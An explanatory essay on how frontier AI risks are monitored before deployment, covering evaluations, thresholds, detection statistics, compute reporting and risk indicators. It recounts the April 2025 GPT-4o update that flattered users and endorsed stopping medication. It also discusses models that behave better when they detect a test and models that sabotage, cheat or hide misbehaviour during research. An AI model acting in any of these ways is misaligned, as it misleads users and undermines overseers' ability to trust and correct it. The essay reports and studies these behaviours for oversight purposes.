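# Monitoring AI risks before deployment, and why it depends on knowing what to observe

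## What does it mean to monitor an AI system before deployment?

Monitoring an AI system before deployment means gathering evidence, while a company is still building and testing a model, about the harm it could do once outsiders can use it. This monitoring mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The people who try to judge their dangers early work inside those companies, in government institutes and in independent testing organisations. All of them must first choose what to observe, because a test or a reporting rule picks up only what someone has decided to look for.

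Deployment, or release, means making a model available to users outside the company that built it, though usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, also counts a company's own use of its model as a kind of deployment. A plainer name for that is internal use, and the difference matters because outsiders can see much less of internal use than of a release.

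### The basic terms

Suppose a company suspects that its next model could help a criminal with little training break into a hospital's computers. Its staff would start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could happen. In this case, the criminal might ask the model to search the hospital's software for a flaw. The model might then find one and write code to exploit it, which the criminal would use to lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

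A capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, such as finding a security flaw, while a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. For example, a model shows a propensity if it breaks into a server when its user asked only for a list of weaknesses. Capabilities and propensities need different tests because a model may have a dangerous skill but rarely use it unprompted, or tend to misbehave but lack the skill to do much harm.

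An evaluation is a structured test of either one. For example, the company might build a copy of a hospital network, cut it off from the internet, and count how many times in 100 attempts the model gets in. That count is an observable, which is something people can measure or record that bears on a risk. It becomes an indicator once someone tracks it over time because a change, such as a jump from 5 successes to 40 between one model and the next, should prompt attention. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which an agreed action is due. The company might promise to hold back any model that succeeds more than 50 times until safeguards have been added. Companies publish such promises in safety frameworks, which describe the risks they test for and what they will do at each threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

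### From chips to updates

Developing a frontier model starts with a plan and an order for chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending on that scale leaves evidence, because chip makers know what they have sold and cloud providers know who has rented it. It is harder for outsiders to tell what the developer intends to train.

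Staff then collect and clean the training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet, and may filter out dangerous knowledge. An observer with a record of what they included and removed could infer a good deal about what the model might have learned. Few outsiders get such a record, because companies disclose little about their training data and do so inconsistently.

The main training run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The most useful thing to observe is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The company knows this figure, and a cloud provider that hosts the run can estimate it. Everyone else usually has to wait for the company to publish information they can use to estimate it.

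Developers then train the model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification, so evaluation starts well before the final check. Normally, only staff see which behaviour the company rewarded and what changed as a result. An outsider who tracks only training compute will miss much of this stage, and that omission has become more serious. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from further training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

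Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in turn before correctly settling on the coffee bean. Developers can inspect these intermediate steps as well as the answer, although the steps may not be a complete record of how the model reached it.

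Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as content filters, web access and tools that let it carry out long tasks. ChatGPT is a system of this kind, and GPT-5 was one of the models inside it. The distinction between model and system matters for monitoring because a test of the model alone can miss what it can do with tools.

Developers often use an AI system internally before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal use as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, for example when engineers let an unreleased model write their company's own code. The system can already do damage at this stage, but the evidence is limited to company logs and what employees know. Kwon and Casper contrast this with release, after which customers, journalists, researchers and competitors look for faults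 whether or not the company cooperates. To narrow this difference, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what their internally used models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge of decisions.

The company tests the model more formally before release. It runs its own evaluations, and red teams (people whose job is to make the model misbehave) look for weaknesses. Outside testers sometimes take part, and what they can observe depends on the access the company gives them. The public typically gets a summary in a model card, which describes the model, its test results and its safety features.

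Many more people can observe a model after its release. If the company runs the model on its own servers and offers it through a website or programming interface, anyone can probe its answers, and the company can study the logs. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, outsiders can examine the model far more closely. But the company cannot recall copies of the weights once people have them, and it has no logs from people who run the model elsewhere.

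After releasing a model, developers keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to new data and tools, so an evaluation from the month of release may describe a version that no longer exists. Users notice some of these changes, but if a full list exists, only the company has it.

Much of the best evidence about a model, such as usage patterns and incident reports, arrives only after the decision to release it. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should therefore match each obligation to the information available when it applies, and should not judge a design by facts that could only emerge in use. This rule is sensible, but it makes the period before release the hardest to govern, because there are fewest observers then and almost all of them work for the developer.

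### Testing, monitoring, auditing and watching the industry

People use "monitoring" loosely for several activities that help answer different questions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) separates assessing AI systems, verifying claims about them and monitoring the wider ecosystem. It treats access, the ability to interact with a system and obtain data about it, as a separate capacity, which outside research depends on. Following one developer over time should count as another form of monitoring.

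The hospital example shows why it is useful to distinguish between these activities. Testing the model produces a score of 40 successful break-ins out of 100 attempts, given this version, these tools and this much effort by the testers. The company must still decide what to do next.

Monitoring the developer means following its conduct over months, including whether it repeated the test after the last update, whether it has begun using the model on its own systems, and whether anyone removed a safeguard to make that easier. A single evaluation cannot show this, however good it is.

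To audit a company's claim, such as that its model falls below the threshold of 50, an auditor checks it against the records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices, using non-public information. They argue that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to do this. An audit can confirm that a company reported its score honestly and still miss a danger that the test didn't cover.

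Monitoring the whole industry means tracking research, chips, investment, new models and harm across many companies. It might reveal that a rival's freely downloadable model now scores 45 on the same test. Holding back the first model would then protect hospitals much less than its developer thought. Industry-wide monitoring would reveal little about any one company's unreleased work.

### Where the idea of government monitoring came from

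Governments already use statistics on inflation, traffic and disease to guide their decisions. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should do the same with data on AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic.

Whittlestone and Clark began with the problem that companies were putting AI on the market faster than officials could learn about it. Governments relied on convening experts now and then, which was too slow. Facial recognition and deepfakes had caught them off guard even though the underlying research had gone on for well over a decade. Whittlestone and Clark saw reason for hope in this, because the field published so much (papers, test scores, estimates of computing power) that an attentive government could have seen both technologies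 coming.

Whittlestone and Clark based their proposal on a distinction between measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, and monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial computer vision systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US standards agency NIST evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Both were periodic audits, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously for systems already in use.

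They also wanted governments to track new capabilities that had not yet reached the market, by following publications, scores on standard tests, and research inputs such as computing power, data and money. Officials would monitor areas of special concern more closely. For example, if AI for attacking computer systems were advancing much faster than AI for defending them, a government could put more money into defence.

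Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the objectives and keep control of the core data and tools, with universities and contractors doing part of the work. Otherwise, they feared, industry would capture the standards and assess itself. They also worried that a government measurement office's findings might never reach policymakers, so they recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a need that some department already had. Without any such scheme, they predicted that governments would lack the tools to address harmful products, that lawmakers would react hastily to surprises, and that private measurement schemes would be built around commercial interests.

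Whittlestone and Clark specify in a footnote that governments would study commercially available AI and seek no more information from companies than an ordinary customer could get. Their plan therefore did not include inspecting unreleased models. The main exception was national security, where they allowed that companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats. The proposal thus depended on AI remaining a fairly open field.

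It did not remain one. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and the construction of the dataset. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by a British research institute, cites this as a reason for the UK government to build monitoring of its own. The study adopts Whittlestone and Clark's definitions and sorts what a government might measure into five groups:

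- inputs such as data, chips and energy
- basic facts about the model and its developer
- the processes the developer followed, including its tests
- direct results, such as the number of users and of recorded accidents
- side effects on others, such as pollution or loss of privacy

Private trackers already covered parts of this, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found them fragile. Some depended on volunteers, and others had stopped publishing. The research group Epoch had catalogued more than 500 notable models, but it relied on developers' disclosures and would miss unreleased models. A government can compel disclosure or receive trade secrets in confidence.

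The study also divides regulators' tools by timing. Some are used before a system reaches users, such as a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under supervision. A sandbox typically takes at least six months to set up, even in a rich country. Other tools, including inspections, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, are mostly used after a system reaches users.

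Within two years of the 2021 plan, proposals had moved from studying products on sale to asking about unreleased models. Of the pilots that the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended, the one that differs most from that plan is a request that companies tell the government when they intend to begin a large training run, which would give the first warning at the planning stage. In the same year, Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone went further in GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggesting that leading developers voluntarily report capability evaluations and computing needs to a government office before and during deployment.

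Governments have since made partial progress. The UK's AI Security Institute has published evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems, and the EU, California and New York have written some reporting duties into law. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

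## Why does monitoring depend on knowing what to observe?

Monitoring can change a decision only if several people complete a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Someone writes a threat model that names a harm. Others work out which observables are relevant to that harm, build an instrument to measure them, and agree on a threshold. Someone with authority then has to act when the measurement crosses that threshold. In the hospital example, the instrument was the copied network, and the agreed action above 50 break-ins was to hold the model back.

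A failure at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look safe. Failures at some steps are harder to discover afterwards than at others.

### What each failure leaves behind

If the model breaks in 60 times and the company releases it anyway, the score stays on file. An auditor can find it and ask who approved the release.

A missing threshold is harder to spot, because running the test looks like diligence. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it tested models for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but used the results more to follow overall progress than to block a launch. Thresholds can also drift. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or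 a competitor's. If break-in scores go from 40 to 45 to 50 to 55 over four models, a company that compares each model only with the previous one will see small increases and pass them all, although the rise is visible when all four scores are compared.

Sometimes a test isn't sensitive enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the company's models scored so close to perfect on its standard test for forbidden content that the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. OpenAI could tell this from the scores, and wrote a harder test. If a grader misreads answers, the company can also fix that by using a better grader to regrade them, as long as it has kept the answers.

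Choosing the wrong thing to observe does more damage, because even an accurate measurement of it will mislead. Ram (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, cites a finding that the performance of chatbots used as medical assistants differed by 61 percentage points between evaluation and deployment. Ram attributes the gap to unstated assumptions in the test protocols that did not hold in real use, rather than to poorly designed benchmarks. Researchers found the gap only because they measured performance in both settings. Ziosi and colleagues see a related weakness in capability thresholds, which serve as a proxy for risk but often neglect the circumstances that affect it. For example, 40 successful break-ins out of 100 are a bigger problem if most hospitals never update their software than if they update it every week.

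A harm that nobody has named does not show up in test results. Suppose the same model also tends to encourage anxious patients to stop taking their medicine. Its score on the break-in test would still be 40. An auditor would see neither a low score nor a blank entry to question, because a table of results has rows only for what somebody decided to test.

Developers have no settled way to close this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because the framework described no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment. Safety engineers in older industries base their work on a list of hazards, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) concludes that it is currently unclear which hazardous events frontier AI developers should list. Published catalogues of AI risks can help, though Ziosi and colleagues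 pass on a warning that these catalogues may give a misleading sense of completeness.

### The arithmetic of detection

One remedy is to test much more. Whether that works depends on p, the rate at which the behaviour occurs; s, the probability that the grader recognises it when it does (the grader's sensitivity); and n, the number of responses graded.

On any one response, the chance that the behaviour occurs and the grader catches it is s × p, so the chance of no detection is 1 − sp. If the responses are independent of one another, the chance of no detection in all n of them is (1 − sp)^n. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

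1 − (1 − sp)^n

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of every 100,000 responses and the company grades 100,000. It should expect about three instances.

| Share of instances the grader recognises (s) | Chance of at least one detection in 100,000 responses | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | about 100,000 |
| 50% | 78% | about 200,000 |
| 10% | 26% | about 1 million |
| 1% | 3% | about 10 million |
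| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

As long as s is above zero, a company can make up for a poor grader by taking more samples. When s is zero, the formula becomes 1 − 1^n, which is zero however large n gets, so more samples can't make up for not knowing what to grade.

Even a good grader can have a sensitivity of zero to a problem it wasn't told to look for. A program told to flag hate speech may do that very well and still pass every answer that flatters the user. People who read the answers may notice something odd that nobody asked them to look for, and methods for finding unlisted problems are meant to raise s above zero in the same way.

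The formula also limits what a company can conclude when a grader flags nothing. If none of n responses is flagged, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the rate of flagged behaviour below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, where zero flags implies a rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That rate is sp, the true rate p multiplied by the share s of cases the grader catches, so dividing by s gives the limit on p. The same result therefore limits p to about 1.15% if the grader misses half of all cases, and doesn't limit p at all if the grader misses every case.

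Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. A model that produced harmful output once in 100 responses would have only a 0.5% chance of producing none in 520 prompts, so a clean result is good evidence against a problem that common. The chance rises to 59% at a rate of one in 1,000 and to 95% at one in 10,000. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not double the odds that the harm rate is half of what people feared. A more sensitive scoring rule can bring such a harm back within the test's range by raising the rate at which the test registers it.

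These figures overstate what real tests can detect, because real samples are rarely independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to answer them alike. In one of Kaur's examples, the prompts come in families of 25 with modestly correlated answers, which reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of prompts. For the model in the table, that would cut a perfect grader's chance of a detection from 95% to roughly 59%.

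The formula also leaves out false alarms. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same simplification, and warns that where this simplification fails, testers need much larger samples and cannot rule out rates below the grader's own error rate. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, staff looking for the three real cases would have to pick them out of about 100 false ones. OpenAI faces this problem when it looks for users in a mental health crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

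A model might behave safely in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast such failures from a limited sample. The researchers estimated how likely each query was to produce a given behaviour, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. However, evaluators still have to specify the behaviour they are looking for before they can use the method.

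In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had new models respond to real conversations from earlier models. They split the question of coverage into a sample-size problem, whether the sample is large enough to contain the misbehaviour, and an auditing problem, whether anyone would recognise it. With about 700,000 conversations, they calculated that they could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour occurring more than about 2.86 times in 100,000. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 instances, with only about a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten.

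That calculation covers only the sample size. For the auditing, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They acknowledge that their only support for this was one fairly common behaviour that the audit picked up in retrospect. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance that it would appear is about 10%.

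Kaur recommends measuring a test's sensitivity, instead of assuming it, with a positive control. This means running the test on a model known to have the dangerous capability and counting how often the test reveals it. Laboratories routinely build such models, Kaur writes, but almost never report the result. They should report it, at least for dangers they know about. Nobody can build a positive control for a danger that nobody has thought of, so a test's sensitivity to such a danger is unknown and probably low.

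### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported examples, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

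OpenAI had run its usual checks on the update. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users also received the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use.

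OpenAI's update to GPT-4o generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers still reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the good scores, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

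The A/B test was a particularly poor guide because people often like flattery. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the A/B test, OpenAI then relied on the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem.

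By Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Testers and ordinary users had noticed some signs of a behaviour that the automated tests could not detect, even though nobody had asked them to look for it.

OpenAI had already named this danger before the episode. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contained the words "don't be sycophantic", and that anyone could download datasets for testing sycophancy. But OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before release, and it had no rule for what to do when experienced testers were uneasy and the scores were good. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a company can know about a danger and still not check for it, but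 only modest evidence about dangers that nobody foresees.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. The GPT-5 system card, published in August, reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so we would expect the model to improve on a similar test. Early measurements on real traffic are better evidence, and in those sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. All of these figures come from OpenAI itself.

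In the same August document, OpenAI said it was still working out how to measure emotional dependency and mental distress. It introduced tests for both in October, with its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and ran them retrospectively on the August version of ChatGPT's default model. That version scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, where 1 would mean that no response broke OpenAI's rules. These were the lowest of its 13 scores in the addendum's table. Its lowest score on a test that existed at launch was 0.653. The October version scored 0.926 on mental health and 0.976 on emotional reliance.

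OpenAI builds all the tests in that table from hard cases that its models were handling badly, so the scores overstate how often the model failed in ordinary use. Such conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though among 500 million users that would be 350,000 people. Readers of the August results could learn that OpenAI was worried about the subject, but they had no measure of how badly the model did.

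### Making developers declare what their tests assume

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a way to expose such gaps before release. They want regulation to require developers to identify the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them as part of the case that a model is safe.

A test of an existing model rests on at least three assumptions. The developer assumes that its threat modelling covers every important way the model could do harm, that the test task is a valid proxy (a model that fails it would also fail at the real task), and that the testers' elicitation brought out the model's full ability. For the hospital test, the company would have to explain why it looked only at break-ins, why its copy of the network was a fair stand-in for real hospitals, and why a determined criminal would get no more out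 of the model than the company's staff did in 100 attempts. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, such as that simpler warning skills will appear before the dangerous one.

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, developers would publish these justifications and outside experts would review them. Development would have to stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify the assumptions. At present, a good score from a doubtful test tends to count in the developer's favour. Under the second condition, it would count for nothing until the developer had defended the test.

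Milder versions of the idea ask for disclosure without the threat of a halt. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to state why they developed a test, which risks it covers and in which contexts its results apply. *Audit Cards* (2025) asks auditors to report and justify six things, including who they are, what they examined and what access they had. Kaur would add the grader's measured performance on a positive control. Each of these disclosures would help readers see the test's limits.

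The proposal is limited because nobody can declare an assumption they don't know they are making. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, report an example from a small interview study. A cyber-security expert told them about safety engineers who had to sign off a car's braking system. The system had between 18 and 23 sensors, all of which used machine learning, but the engineers believed there was no machine learning on the vehicle. They would probably not have listed that belief as an assumption, because they had no reason to doubt it.

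But the expert did know how the sensors worked, so if the engineers had written down their assumptions, someone with that knowledge could have corrected them. Publication is a remedy for the many unexamined assumptions that are invisible to the person who signs but obvious to someone else. It might well have worked for GPT-4o, because an outsider who compared a list of OpenAI's release tests with its Model Spec could have noticed that no test covered a forbidden behaviour. It is less certain that any outsider would have had time, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year and thought this one too subtle to announce prominently.

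That leaves the dangers that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart partly address these by including comprehensive threat modelling among the assumptions that a developer must declare. The developer cannot name a danger it has missed, but it must assert that it has missed nothing important and give its reasons. Other people can then challenge that claim, even if the results show no sign of a gap.

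It is much less clear what would justify such a claim. Nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete, so requiring proof would in effect ban frontier models, while if regulators accepted a plain assurance, every filing would soon contain the same boilerplate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which makes a similar proposal, warns that filling in a checklist is not enough. It calls for independent assessment where the consequences are severe, where people dispute the assumptions, or where an institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. All three conditions hold for frontier AI.

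Developers cannot show that their list of dangers is complete, so it would be more workable to require them to justify how they searched for dangers. They could report who looked for unlisted problems, for how long, with what access to the model, and what they found. The framework that scored 0% for identifying unknown risks would fail this requirement, even if no one knew which danger its developer had missed. Meeting the requirement would not prove that a model has no unlisted dangers, because even a careful search can miss them.

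## Which facts about an AI developer and its models should be tracked?

The facts worth tracking about a developer and its models are those that would change somebody's decision. Nuclear power and aviation have established methods for choosing such facts, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts these methods to AI.

### Key risk indicators

Campos and colleagues start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk a developer commits not to exceed. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires catastrophic failures to happen less than once per billion flight hours. A rougher limit for AI might be a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set such limits through a democratic process. Until regulators do, developers set the limits implicitly through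 the safeguards they choose.

The developer then picks two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for a risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of malicious requests that get past them. The developer sets their thresholds in pairs, so if the hacking score reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the developer pauses development until they can.

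Suppose that criminals try to use a model against hospitals 200 times a year, and that 40% of attempts succeed if the safeguards don't stop them, as in the test on the copied network. The expected number of successful attacks per year is:

attempts × success rate × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

If the tolerance is four attacks a year, and a model succeeds in 40% of the 200 yearly attempts when nothing blocks them, the safeguards may let through at most 5% of attempts, because 200 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 4. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would need safeguards that let through no more than 3.3%. If the developer's best safeguards let through 10%, it shouldn't release any model that succeeds more than 20% of the time. Setting any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determines the third.

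These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Campos and colleagues also use a fictional example, in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a particular level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. They acknowledge that linking scores to risk in this way is still difficult. But a developer that attempts the calculation at least has to state what it thinks a test score implies about risk in the real world.

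The calculation also shows why tracking capability is not enough. If criminals make 400 attempts a year instead of 200, the expected number of attacks doubles to eight, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to track external indicators too, such as criminals' use of language models and new tools that make an existing model more capable.

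### Chips and training compute

Training compute is the earliest useful indicator, because a developer has to plan and budget for it before the model exists. GovAI gave this as a reason to ask companies for the figure at least a month before training begins. Anyone who knows the plan can estimate it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

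For example, 50,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

As the European think tank CFG notes, the EU AI Act attaches reporting requirements to training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order did so above 10^26. President Trump revoked that order in 2025, but California has since adopted the 10^26 threshold. The cluster in the example would pass 10^25 FLOP after about six days and 10^26 after about 58. These thresholds identify the few models that may deserve close attention before there is a model to test. Crossing one means that the developer has more to report, not that the model is dangerous.

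Compute matters to nearly every threat model, but only indirectly. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, greater capability makes some harms possible, and whether they happen depends on the model's propensities, its safeguards and its users. Two models with identical training compute could differ greatly in their biology capabilities if one developer removed data about pathogens and the other added genetic sequences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), rates compute trends among the most robust signals of where AI is heading, while noting that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, under human direction.) Better algorithms also achieve the same results with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over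 time.

The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. Capabilities are closer to what matters than compute is, but no one can apply this definition to a model that hasn't been trained yet. Compute is best used to decide when to start examining a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a regulator to approve frontier models, would have developers state the planned number of operations before training. Developers can also save intermediate versions of a model during training, so a regulator that knew the schedule could arrange to have some of them tested.

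### Capabilities and propensities

In biology and chemistry, the usual threat model is that a model helps someone with modest training make a weapon. Written questions are a cheap way to test what the model knows, but an attacker needs more than knowledge. An uplift study measures the threat more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, likens these studies to randomised controlled trials, which give better evidence than automated tests but can cost more and take longer. Records of training data can also mislead. Campos and colleagues point out that a model may now help with biological weapons by using material it reads during a conversation, even if that material was not in its training data.

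Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by counting its successful attacks on practice targets, as in the hospital example. Such tests can become too easy, as OpenAI's test for forbidden content did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, saturated all of the company's cyber evaluations.

A model's ability to work autonomously matters to any threat model in which an AI system acts for a long time without supervision. One measure of this ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model may have a long time horizon on self-contained tasks with clear goals and still struggle with a vague assignment that involves several teams.

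Before release, developers and any outside testers they admit hold most of these results. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need access before it goes on sale. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes that developers report even earlier, when they first identify a precursory capability, meaning a weaker skill that precedes a dangerous one. In the hospital case, this might be the ability to find a software flaw but not yet exploit it. Such a report is useful as a warning only if the weaker skill appears before the dangerous one.

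Tracking propensities such as deception addresses a different threat model, in which the AI system does harm that no user requested. Testers typically give a model an opportunity to sabotage its task, cheat or conceal what it has done, and count how often it does so. The main difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a reassuring score that is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

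### Safeguards and security

A developer can test its safeguards against misuse with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Before release, it can measure how many of a standard set succeed, and after release, it can count successful jailbreaks per month. Campos and colleagues suggest both as control indicators. However, a standard set contains only known attacks, and a falling monthly count could mean either that the safeguards have improved or that attackers have learned to avoid notice.

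A developer's security should be tracked because someone could steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards. RAND defines five security levels according to how capable an attacker the developer could keep out. Only the developer has the evidence to determine its level, but it has an obvious interest in the result, so Campos and colleagues want outsiders to audit it.

These measures become more important as models improve. Once a model is clearly able to do serious harm, the developer can no longer use a capability test to justify releasing it, and needs evidence that the harm won't happen. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that could strongly guarantee this for a large language model.

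### The automation of AI research

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. This could speed up progress until dangerous capabilities arrive before the defences against them. It could also cause employees to lose track of how their company builds its models, so that errors or deliberate sabotage by an AI system go unnoticed.

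Forecasters disagree about how much acceleration to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which they estimated the probability that AI progress in the next few years would be fast enough to match the advances of 2018 to 2024 within two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with strong records) gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure may be too low, because Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by a wide margin.

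Automating AI research could weaken or strengthen human oversight of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets. AI widens the gap if it produces more work than people can check, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. It narrows the gap if it makes fewer errors than people, or frees them to spend more time checking. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to find out which is happening, and rate how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

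| Metric | What it records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI's score on tasks such as replicating a paper | High | Low |
| Team comparisons | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of planted sabotage that the company's checks catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to sabotage, cheat or deceive | High | Low to moderate |
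| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers say AI speeds up their work | High | Low |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
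| Defect reviews | Share of AI-made work with faults, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
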